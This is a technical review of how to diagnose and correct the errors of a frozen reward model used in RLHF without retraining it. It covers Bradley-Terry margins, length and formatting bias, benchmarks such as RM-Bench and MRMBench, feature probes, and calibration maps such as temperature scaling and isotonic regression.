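# Correcting a reward model without retraining it: methods, limits and evidence

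## Reward models and the places where a frozen one can be corrected

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, a single number that estimates how well people would like the response. Developers of language models use it in place of human judges, who cannot read the hundreds of thousands of responses used to train a chatbot. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns from their choices, and a separate language model, the policy, then learns to write responses that score well.

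Faults in a reward model's scores pass into the policy trained on them. If the reward model scores long answers too high, the policy will tend to become long-winded. Developers can retrain the reward model on better data, but this requires new preference labels and a lot of computing. They can instead keep the large network frozen, which means its weights are not updated, and add a small component that changes its scores. This component is called a post-hoc correction, or adapter.

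### Backbone, features and output layer

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) divides reward models into those that return a number, generative ones that write a critique, and hybrids that do both. The numerical kind consists of a large Transformer, called the backbone, and a very small output layer on top of it, which many papers call the value head or reward head. The backbone usually starts from a language model.

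The backbone processes prompt and response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a long vector of activations at each. The vector at the last token has the whole text behind it, and most implementations take this one, from the final layer, as the features h(x, y) of prompt x and response y. The output layer is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up:

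r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

In a typical model with eight billion parameters, w has about four thousand entries. The information the model extracts from a response can affect the score only through those entries.

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, with a linear layer added on top of its last Transformer layer. Training then adjusts the language model and the linear layer together.

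### Why only margins are learned

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one people preferred. To learn from them, developers need a rule that turns two scores into a probability, and nearly all use the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

p = sigmoid(r1 − r2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

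where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The difference r1 − r2 is the margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected) over all pairs. A pair with a margin of 2 in the right direction adds 0.13 to this loss, and the same margin in the wrong direction adds 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), so wrongly ordered pairs push hardest on the weights and well-separated pairs hardly push at all.

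*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. An incorrect copy, with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", scored 4.47. That copy with seven more words at the end, about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct explanation a 0.502 probability of being preferred to the short incorrect one and a 0.455 probability of being preferred to the longer one.

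The loss contains differences of scores and nothing else. Add any amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, so that every response to that prompt goes up by the same number, and the margin stays put:

(r1 + f(x)) − (r2 + f(x)) = r1 − r2

Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by such an f(x), which depends on the prompt alone. They prove that equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities and lead to the same optimal policy in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty. A score of 4.66 on one prompt and 2.10 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better, because training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. Similarly, a correction that lowers the scores of all answers to mathematics questions by the same amount changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. To affect preferences,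 a correction must change the scores of two responses to the same prompt by different amounts. In practice, f(x) does matter when someone filters a dataset by keeping every response above a fixed score across prompts, and nothing guarantees its value.

### What the scores are for

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. Developers can also train the policy on the highest-scoring responses, a method called rejection sampling. Both methods depend only on which response scores highest. With the three sentences about the cat, best-of-3 returns the long, incorrect one.

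Scores can also be used to label training pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without using a reward model during training. Its loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score replaced by β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy, π_ref is a fixed reference copy of it and β is a constant. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. People can label the pairs, but a reward model is cheaper. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had a policy write five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions, scored the roughly 300,000 responses and used the scores to label DPO pairs. The labels record which response scored higher but not by how much, so a margin of 0.01 produces the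 same label as a margin of 5. A correction to the scores therefore affects DPO training only if it changes which responses are labelled preferred and rejected.

Online reinforcement learning makes fuller use of the numbers. The policy writes responses during training, the reward model scores them at once, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy towards the higher scores. Left alone, this would carry the policy into odd regions of text where the reward model's scores mean little, and scores would rise while quality fell (overoptimisation). Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and maximise the average of

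r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

in which the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution: the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). The size of a margin now matters a great deal. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used β = 0.05 in their PPO runs. At that setting a margin of 0.18, the lead of the long wrong sentence over the correct one, multiplies the odds between the two responses by exp(3.6), or about 37. Real training stops well short of this optimum, and reward models differ in the spread of their scores, but the formula shows how a scoring error that looks negligible can dominate a policy. Doubling all scores has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, whereas it would leave best-of-n and the DPO labels untouched.

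### Four places to attach a correction

The simplest way to correct a frozen reward model is to adjust its score afterwards. Huang and colleagues treat the score as an underlying reward plus a bias that depends only on some measurable property c of the response, such as its length in characters. They estimate the bias from a batch of responses that already have scores, and subtract it. The correction needs no access to the network, so it also works on a model behind a commercial interface, on the scores implicit in a DPO-trained policy or on a language model used as a judge. In the cat example, any length penalty totalling more than 0.18 for those seven words ranks the correct sentence first again. A length penalty does not help with the pair whose sentences differ in one word. The errors that a correction can fix depend on what information about the response the backbone has encoded.

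Further in, a correction can change the internal activations while the backbone is running. Suppose that a direction v in the space of activations (a vector of length 1) carries length and little else. Subtracting the component along v from the features gives h − (h · v)v, and the output layer then computes its score from what remains. When the edit falls on the final features, it amounts to changing the output layer, since

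w · (h − (h · v)v) = (w − (w · v)v) · h

An edit in an earlier layer has no such equivalent, because the later layers transform the altered activations nonlinearly. Either edit requires the model's weights and a method for finding v.

Developers can also correct a frozen reward model at its output layer. They can replace w with new weights, or with a small network that takes the same features as input, and fit the replacement to new preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The backbone has to run only once on each response because the features can be saved, and fitting a few thousand weights to them takes little computation.

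Finally, a correction can combine several frozen reward models, for instance by averaging their scores. Each model's arbitrary constant f(x) then becomes part of a joint constant, which cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared. The constants do matter under a cautious rule that takes the lowest score from any model, because if one model happens to sit lower on a given prompt, its scores will determine every comparison there. Such rules need a common zero point for each prompt. Even a plain average needs a common scale, or the model with the widest spread of scores dominates.

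A small head counts as a correction although gradient descent fits it, because the gradients stop at the features and the backbone's computation stays the same. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) counts as retraining and falls outside this list. It keeps each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices, so that the network computes with W + BA. Engineers often call these additions "adapters" too, but the gradients pass through the backbone, and the features change for every input. Averaging the weights of several reward models, which Huang and colleagues list among earlier remedies for bias, also falls outside the list, because it produces a backbone that none of the originals had and requires all of them to have been fine-tuned already. The distinction is partly a convention, since an edit to an early layer changes the later activations as well. Such an edit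 differs from LoRA because no gradient update has changed the backbone.

### The benchmarks

Researchers mostly judge whether a correction helped by measuring pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Random guessing scores 50%. Ordinary preference data make a poor test because human labellers disagree, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) note in *RewardBench* limits accuracy on older test sets to 60 to 70%. Their benchmark has 2,985 examples, each with a prompt, a chosen response that is verifiably better, and a rejected one. There are 358 examples in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard (trick questions and near misses), 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning (code and mathematics).

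A reward model can do well on many of RewardBench's chat pairs by recognising the style of strong models, a weakness that matters for work on bias. In these pairs, a strong model wrote the chosen response and a weak one wrote the rejected response, for example GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 99.4% on the Chat section in 2024.

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to close this gap. For most of its 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response. The incorrect responses contain subtle errors, such as a false fact in a chat answer, code that fails its unit tests, or a wrong result in mathematics. GPT-4o then rewrote each response to produce a concise version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text, lists). Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one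 gives nine pairs per prompt, which fall into three splits.

| Chosen response | against concise rejected | against detailed plain rejected | against detailed Markdown rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed plain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The better response is more elaborate than the worse one in the benchmark's Easy pairs, and less elaborate in its Hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that relies on length or Markdown will therefore do well on Easy and badly on Hard. FsfairX, which is nearly perfect on RewardBench's chat pairs, scored 86.5% on Easy, 71.3% on Normal and 43.3% on Hard, where chance would give 50%.

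The overall figure is the mean of the three splits, so a gain on Hard can hide a loss on Easy. In Liu and colleagues' table, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct shows the opposite bias, scoring 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. A correction that overshoots would produce the same pattern. A length correction can also raise Normal accuracy in the chat domain, where the detailed plain-text rejected responses average 406 tokens and the chosen ones 351.

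RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, compares one correct response with three incorrect ones, which lowers the score of random guessing to 25%. It has 1,865 prompts in six equally weighted domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. Prompts in the ties domain have several right answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven, and the reward model should score all of them above every wrong one, with a gap between right and wrong that is larger than the spread among the right answers. Everywhere else in these benchmarks, only the order of the scores counts, so a correction that makes the margins more accurate without reordering any responses doesn't change the results.

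AlpacaEval measures policies, so it is the usual test of how a corrected reward model affects the policy trained with it. The policy and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the policy's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the plain win rate. The judge favors longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model's win rate fell from 50% to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

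The length-controlled win rate is itself a post-hoc correction, applied to the judge. It uses a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms: which model wrote the answer, the difference in length between the two answers (through a function that flattens out for large differences), and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero then gives the win rate as if both answers had been equally long. Under this measure, the concise and verbose versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%, a gap of 9.7 points, compared with 41.4 before the correction. A small gain in the length-controlled rate can therefore still come from longer or shorter answers. The ranking of models also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where human users vote between anonymous models, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98.

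## Identifying the error and whether any correction can reach it

A low benchmark score shows that a reward model ranks responses badly, but not why. The cause matters because a component added after training can use only the information it receives, which may be the score, a measured property of the text, or the reward model's features. A reward model can have the wrong scale, respond to a spurious attribute, or give the wrong weight to qualities that its features encode. Its features may also fail to encode a distinction that people care about, or the labels it learned from may misstate what people want. Several of these errors often occur together.

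### A test for each error

A reward model has the wrong scale when it ranks responses well but its margins are too large or too small. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a margin of 2 into a 0.88 probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. If they prefer it in only 70% of such pairs, the margin should be about 0.85, so the model overstates it by a factor of 2.4. To find this error, developers group held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with the share of pairs in which people agreed with the model. Pairwise accuracy cannot reveal the error, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) warns that researchers who look only at benchmark performance may overlook calibration faults.

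This check is worth running separately on hard prompts. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language-model judge that needed only about a hundred labels for debiasing and calibration. A policy trained on the judge's probabilities gained 4.65 points on the mathematics test MATH500, as much as a policy trained with the answer key. But on problems the policy mostly failed, the calibration did not hold and the judge's reward did worse than the answer key.

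For spurious attributes, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) offers a formal definition. It divides the attributes of an answer A to a question Q into causal ones, C_i(Q, A), and spurious ones, S_j(A), each with the value +1 or −1. The true reward depends on the causal attributes alone:

R* = Σ θ_i C_i + Σ θ_ik C_i C_k

Unlike correctness, the presence of bold text doesn't depend on the question. A reward model fitted to preference data may also give weight to S_j, or to a product such as C_i S_j. With such a product, the attribute's effect depends on the quality of the answer. For example, if Markdown raises the scores of correct answers more than those of wrong ones, a fixed penalty for Markdown will be too large for some answers and too small for others.

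The test for a spurious attribute is to change it while keeping the content the same, and see whether the score changes. RM-Bench does this with restyled responses, and FsfairX's steep drop in accuracy from Easy to Hard is the kind of result that reveals such an attribute. A correlation between score and length is weaker evidence, because longer answers are sometimes better.

Overall accuracy can hide this error too. *R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which write out their reasons, and uses Gemini-3-Pro to check whether those reasons agree with a reference judgment. The rate at which RRM-32B picked the right response for unsound reasons was 59.0% on the benchmark HelpSteer3, 36.7% on RewardBench 2 and 62.4% on PPE-Preference. For Qwen3-14B, the rates were 40.0%, 20.1% and 36.9%. A numerical reward model writes no reasons, so developers have to rely on rewritten responses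 instead.

In other cases the features contain the right information, but the output layer combines it in the wrong proportions. A reward model might encode both the correctness of an answer and the warmth of its tone, but give tone too much weight. People do like a friendly answer, so removing tone's influence completely would be a new error. To test for wrong weighting, developers fit a new output layer to the frozen features using fresh preference pairs, then compare it with the old one on pairs that neither was trained on. If the new layer ranks them clearly better, the error was in the old weights.

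If the new layer does no better than chance on some distinction, even with many labels and with a small neural network in place of the linear layer, the features probably do not encode that distinction. Nearly equal scores are not enough to show that the features lack it. The two sentences about Schrödinger's cat that differ in one word scored almost the same, perhaps because their features are nearly the same. But their features may instead differ greatly in a direction almost perpendicular to w, in which case a new w could tell the sentences apart.

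Every test that compares scores with labels fails if the labels don't match what people want, so developers should check the labels first. They can ask experts to judge a random sample again, or use an answer key where one exists, and look for disagreements that mostly go in the same direction. Random mistakes do much less harm. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes a labeller whose probability of picking the better of two responses rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the gap in true quality grows. In its worked example, the labels are right 67.5% of the time when the gaps are small relative to the labeller's skill, and 84.3% when the product of the labeller's squared skill and the variance in quality is ten times larger. This labeller is never more likely to choose the worse response, so the mistakes average out over many labels.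 But a labeller who regularly prefers a confident falsehood to a hedged truth is right less than half the time on those pairs, and more labels from that person train the reward model to favour the wrong answer more strongly.

Standard benchmarks may not detect such a fault. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports how label noise affects reward models trained on graded preferences. With systematically shifted labels, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean labels. With completely random labels, average accuracy fell to 0.532 on RewardBench and 0.452 on RM-Bench. Accuracy depends only on the direction of preferences, and the shift probably changed their stated strength more than their direction.

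### An increasing map cannot change the order

Some corrections take only the score as input. One such correction applies a strictly increasing function g, where g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b, to every score for one prompt.

1. If one response scored higher than another before, it still does. No pair changes its order, so pairwise accuracy stays the same.
2. The response that scored higher than all the others still does, so best-of-n returns the same response.
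3. The lowest-scoring response also stays lowest. Anyone who builds DPO pairs from the best and worst responses therefore gets the same pairs.

The argument doesn't require comparing responses to different prompts, so g can even vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose responses A, B and C score 1.0, 2.0 and 2.5, but people would rank B first, C second and A last.

| Map | A | B | C | Best-of-3 | DPO pair | Pairs in the right order |
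|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | C | C over A | 2 of 3 |
| r / 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.25 | C | C over A | 2 of 3 |
| exp(r) | 2.72 | 7.39 | 12.18 | C | C over A | 2 of 3 |
| sigmoid(r) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 | C | C over A | 2 of 3 |

C always scores higher than B, by between 0.04 and 4.79. When the lead is 0.5, a correction must lower C by more than 0.5 relative to B to put B first, and it needs some information besides the score to do so. For instance, if C is 300 characters longer, a penalty of 0.2 per 100 characters leaves C 0.1 below B.

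The result applies to temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a positive constant. It nearly applies to isotonic regression, which fits a function that never decreases. The function can have flat steps, which may create ties but never reverse the order of two scores. Ensembles are an exception, since rescaling one model before averaging can change the final order.

### When the right order is enough

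For some uses, a reward model with the wrong scale needs no correction at all. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to learn the true reward up to an increasing transformation. They write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one, and ask that

(r̂(x1, y1) − r̂(x2, y2)) · (r(x1, y1) − r(x2, y2)) > 0

for any two prompt-response pairs. They call this order consistency. It implies that r̂ is a strictly increasing function of r. They say that this is sufficient for optimisation by sampling, such as best-of-n, and for contextual bandits, in which a system chooses one action in each situation and receives a reward for it. The condition also covers responses to different prompts, which is more than best-of-n requires.

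On this view, Bradley-Terry training has a harder goal than necessary, because it requires accurate probabilities as well as the right order. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method. They train an ordinary classifier to predict from a single response whether that response won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score.

The researchers compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry training in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models replaced human labellers. Each method trained only a small component on features from a frozen backbone. The researchers then sampled 500 responses per prompt, kept the one with the highest score and measured its quality with the labelling reward model. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry training did better when fewer than 10% of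 the labels were wrong.

Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will put most pairs in their true order, but the conditions are demanding. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.1, the model must agree with 99.5% of the labels, and the labellers must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all kinds of pair. Even then, the theorem guarantees the right order for only about 70% of pairs, minus the share on which the labellers are less reliable. Ordinary preference labels are much noisier than this, so the experiments support the method better than the theorem does.

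The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, because PPO would have required a separate fine-tuning run for each setup. This matters because the best policy under a KL penalty depends on the size of the reward margins. An increasing map can also change the order of average scores. In the example above, a policy that always writes B averages 2.0, and one that writes A and C equally often averages 1.75. After the exponential map, the second policy has the higher average, 7.45 against 7.39. Order consistency is therefore a good standard for best-of-n and for labelling DPO pairs, but not for PPO.

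### Responses with the same features

A different limit applies to corrections that read only the features h, which must give the same score to any two responses to a prompt that have exactly the same h. The existing output layer gives both responses w · h + b, a new layer with weights v and constant c gives both v · h + c, and a small neural network f gives both f(h). The margin between the responses is therefore 0 and the preference probability is 0.5, however many labels developers use to fit the correction.

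Sun and colleagues prove that a small network fitted to frozen features approaches the true reward as comparisons accumulate, assuming the true reward is a function of those features. If it isn't, the network approaches the best approximation the features allow, and more comparisons can't remove the remaining error.

Nearly identical features cause a similar problem. For a linear output layer, the margin is at most the length of the weight vector times the distance between the two feature vectors. If the features of two responses are 0.01 apart, a margin of 1 requires a weight vector of length at least 100. Such large weights also magnify every irrelevant difference along the same direction.

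A linear layer also can't rank a response above two others when its features lie exactly halfway between theirs, because it gives that response the average of their scores. This could be a problem if people prefer medium-length answers to short or long ones and the features change steadily with length. A small neural network can give the middle response the highest score, so developers should try one before concluding that the information is missing.

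A correction can avoid the limit by using information from elsewhere. It can use the character count of the text, add the score of a second reward model with different features, or edit an earlier layer that still separates the two responses. If none of these sources separates the responses, the backbone has to change.

### What MRMBench finds in the features

Researchers use probes to find out what features encode. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the response from the frozen features. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo et al., 2026) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of such tests for reward models. It covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from the dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the others from HelpSteer, in which annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on every quality.

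Each quality has an Easy version with two classes and a Hard version with three. For helpfulness, the Easy version labels ratings of 0 to 2 "unhelpful" and ratings of 3 and 4 "helpful", while the Hard version puts ratings of 2 in a separate class. Wang and colleagues multiply the features by a new weight matrix with one column per class, and train only this matrix. They make one pass through the training data and measure accuracy on about 1,000 new responses.

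A longer version of the paper, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), adds the number of training examples in each class. The table gives the Easy results for two reward models and one general language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The longer version lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct among baselines without preference training, although the main text describes the baselines as trained on preference data.

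| Quality | Training labels | Share in the largest class | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12,215 | 53% | 80.4% | 90.9% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 13,391 | 58% | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 12,996 | 60% | 69.4% | 72.6% | 74.5% |
| Coherence | 9,829 | 68% | 67.0% | 69.9% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 13,875 | 87% | 89.1% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
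| Verbosity | 14,735 | 75% | 79.1% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Average | | | 75.2% | 79.6% | 74.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from such results that preference training leads reward models to capture human preferences in their features. On Hard, the Llama baseline averaged 62.0% and GPM-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 67.0%. No model ranked high on all six qualities.

The Easy scores are less impressive than they look. RM-Gemma-2B and an unrelated reward model with three billion parameters had identical scores of 54.5%, 71.7% and 74.5% on the first three qualities and 82.2% on verbosity, probably because their probes gave the most common answer every time. If so, a probe that learned nothing would average about 74%, and GPM-Llama's 79.6% should be compared with that figure rather than 50%. Only the harmlessness results, where accuracy rises from 54.5% to 90.9%, are clear evidence of information in the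 features.

The weak results do not prove that the other qualities are missing, because the new classifiers may have had too little training. They were trained for one pass through the data in batches of 128, or roughly 80 to 115 updates, with a learning rate of at most 0.00005. Developers who run their own probes should balance the classes, train until accuracy stops improving, and report the score of a classifier that always gives the most common answer. The harmlessness probe took only 0.63 hours on two A800 GPUs for a model with eight billion parameters, and 2.65 hours for one with 27 billion.

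In both models it examines, GPM-Llama-3.1-8B and GPM-Gemma-2B, the longer version also found that probes were more accurate on the final layer than on the three earlier layers tested. For these six qualities, at least, using an earlier layer would do little to improve a correction.

Probe accuracy seems to be related to how well a reward model trains a policy. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two language models and five amounts of preference data between 50,000 and 400,000 examples, and used each in PPO. For every quality, the correlation between Hard accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. In the longer version of the paper, the correlation with overall win rate is 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. But ten models is a small sample, and they differed mainly in their amount of training data, so any measure that improves with more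 data would correlate with the win rate. The result doesn't show that raising probe accuracy in some other way would improve a policy.

The features can also help identify responses whose scores are less reliable. Wang and colleagues averaged the features of responses with the same label, and during PPO discarded any response whose features were far from all of these averages. The trained policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, against 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. A strict threshold, however, removed nearly half the samples and lowered the win rate.

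A probe shows what information the features contain but not whether the score uses it, so to diagnose an error, developers also need to measure how the score ranks answers. If the probe identifies correct answers reliably but the score often ranks them below incorrect ones, the output layer has the wrong weights. If the probe also fails, the features may lack the distinction, or the probe may have had too few labels.

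### Information that a few hundred labels cannot recover

Two different texts almost never produce identical features, so the number of labels is usually what limits a correction. Suppose there are 300 preference pairs and the model has 4,096 features. Each pair gives one difference vector, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. If these 300 vectors are linearly independent, some weight vector gives every pair a margin of exactly 1, even if a coin flip decided which response to call preferred. A new output layer can therefore reach 100% accuracy on its training pairs without having learned anything, so it should be judged only on held-out pairs. Held-out accuracy is also noisy, and a result of 60% on 200 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%.

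The theory of Sun and colleagues gives an idea of how bad the problem could be. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error of a fitted network shrinks with the number of comparisons n as

n^(−s / (s + d))

where d is the number of features and s grows with the smoothness of the true reward. With s = 2 and d = 4,096, going from 300 comparisons to 300,000 lowers the bound by only 0.3%. The bound covers the worst case, and real preferences probably depend on far fewer directions than 4,096. Still, their experiments used between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, and MRMBench uses about 10,000 to 15,000 per quality. Neither is evidence that a few hundred labels would be enough for a new output layer. The hundred or so labels in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* served to debias and calibrate a judge, which can require far fewer fitted numbers than a new output layer.

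Developers can check whether they have too few labels by fitting the probe to 100, 200, 400 and 800 of them and measuring held-out accuracy each time. If accuracy is still rising at 800, more labels should help, and so might a smaller probe that uses only a few directions in the features. If accuracy stays close to what always guessing the most common answer would achieve, and a probe for an easier property such as harmlessness succeeds with the same number of labels, the features probably don't encode the distinction in a form this probe can use.

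### From error to correction

The table lists the label check first because the other tests that use labels depend on it. The tests are worth repeating after each correction, since removing one error can expose another.

| Error | Test | Weakest correction that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Labels misstate what people want | Experts or an answer key judge a sample again, and the disagreements lean one way | New labels for the affected comparisons, then the correction that the other tests point to |
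| Wrong scale | Predicted probabilities differ from observed preference rates, while the order is mostly right | An increasing map of the score; none for best-of-n or DPO labels |
| Spurious attribute | The score moves when the attribute changes and the content does not | Subtracting the attribute's effect from the score; editing the features or refitting the output layer if the effect depends on content |
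| Wrong weighting of encoded qualities | A new output layer on the frozen features ranks held-out pairs better than the old one | A new linear output layer, or a small network if the best response lies between two others |
| Distinction missing from the features | Linear and small nonlinear probes stay near the rate of the most common answer as labels increase | A signal from outside the final features, such as a second reward model; otherwise retraining |

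## Rescaling the scores

When a reward model ranks responses well but its margins are too large or too small, the easiest repair is to pass each score through a fixed function, which requires neither the text nor the features. An increasing function keeps responses to a prompt in the same order, so it can't change pairwise accuracy. It can improve the model's preference probabilities, its predicted ratings, or a policy trained on the size of the scores.

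### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). For each held-out pair, the model's confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability of the response it scores higher, sigmoid(|margin|), which lies between 0.5 and 1. Developers sort the pairs into groups by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where N is the number of pairs, n_b the number in group b, conf_b their average confidence and acc_b the share in which people preferred the higher-scoring response. Suppose 600 pairs have an average confidence of 0.60 and the model is right on 58% of them, while 400 pairs have an average confidence of 0.95 and the model is right on 73%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.22, or 0.10.

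Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audits models that choose among options and attach a probability to each. He notes that ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped and comes out too high when the groups are small. This overestimate is a serious problem for anyone with a few hundred preference labels. If every group held 20 pairs with a confidence of 0.75, a perfectly calibrated model would still show an ECE of about 0.08 by chance.

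A low ECE also doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave every response the same score would assign a probability of 0.5 to every pair, pick the right response half the time, and have an ECE of zero. Brom therefore also reports two proper scores, which a model can optimize on average only by giving the true probabilities. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between probability and outcome. The other is the average negative log of the probability assigned to the observed outcome, which for preference pairs is the Bradley-Terry loss.

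### Temperature, affine and isotonic maps

| Map | Held-out data | Objective | Fitted numbers | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: r / T | Preference pairs | Bradley-Terry loss | 1 | T grows without limit; small margins come out underconfident while large ones stay overconfident |
| Affine: a·r + b | Ratings of single responses | Squared error | 2 | a is zero or negative; errors curve with the score; predictions leave the rating scale |
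| Isotonic: steps that never go down | Ratings or pass/fail labels | Squared error | One per step | Long flat steps; end steps that rest on a few labels; probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 |

To fit a temperature T, developers take labelled pairs that the reward model did not train on. They choose the T that minimises the average of −log sigmoid(m / T), where m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss is convex in 1/T, so a one-dimensional search finds the minimum. Developers should check the result on other pairs that they did not use in the fit.

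If a model's margins are all 3 in size, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will agree with it on 95% of pairs. If people agree on only 73%, the loss is lowest when sigmoid(3 / T) equals 0.73, which gives a T of about 3. This correction lowers the average loss from 0.859 to 0.583. A model that gave every pair even odds would have a loss of 0.693, so the uncorrected model had a higher loss than one with no information, even though it ranked 73% of the pairs correctly.

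One temperature can't correct an error that varies with the size of the margin. If the model is right on 73% of pairs with a margin of 1, those margins need no change. If it is right on 80% of pairs with a margin of 3, those margins need a T of about 2.2, so no single value suits both groups. Brom cites earlier work in which a single temperature failed more at some confidence levels than at others, and also failed when the data changed. In his own tests, a confidence threshold set on English text to guarantee 95% accuracy among accepted decisions met that guarantee in 8 of 51 locales. If the fitted T grows without limit, the model's ranking of the held-out pairs is close to chance and there is nothing to calibrate.

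An affine map, a × score + b, is useful when people rate single responses, for instance from 0 to 100, and developers want the score to predict the rating. The developers fit a and b by ordinary least squares. With only preference pairs, they could not estimate b, because it cancels from the difference between two scores. The map would then be equivalent to dividing the scores by a temperature of 1 / a.

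Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should not predict a lower rating. The standard algorithm sorts the responses by score and starts with each response's own rating as its prediction. Wherever a prediction is lower than the one before it, the algorithm groups the two and replaces both with the average of the group's ratings. It repeats this until the predictions never decrease. Suppose five responses, from lowest score to highest, have ratings of 20, 50, 40, 30 and 80. The algorithm first groups 50 and 40, which average 45. The next rating, 30, is lower than 45, so it joins the group and the average becomes 40. The final predictions are 20, 40, 40, 40 and 80.

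The three middle responses now tie, although the reward model had given them different scores. Best-of-n has no rule for choosing among tied responses, a tied pair gives no preference label for DPO, and measured pairwise accuracy depends on how the benchmark counts ties. Adding a tiny multiple of the original score restores their original order.

Developers can also fit an isotonic map to the margin between two scores, r1 − r2, instead of to the scores themselves. This improves the stated probability for each pair but usually gives no corrected score for a single response, because a nonlinear function of the margin usually can't be written as a difference between two new scores. The method suits systems that report confidence in a comparison, but not those that require a reward for each response.

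### What retraining achieves

Developers who can afford to retrain can build calibration into the model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains Qwen2.5 language models to rate a response from 1 to 9. Instead of a single score, the ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM) outputs a probability for each rating, taken from the probabilities of the nine digits as the next token. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that its rating is higher:

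P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ_s p_chosen(s) · P(rejected rating < s)

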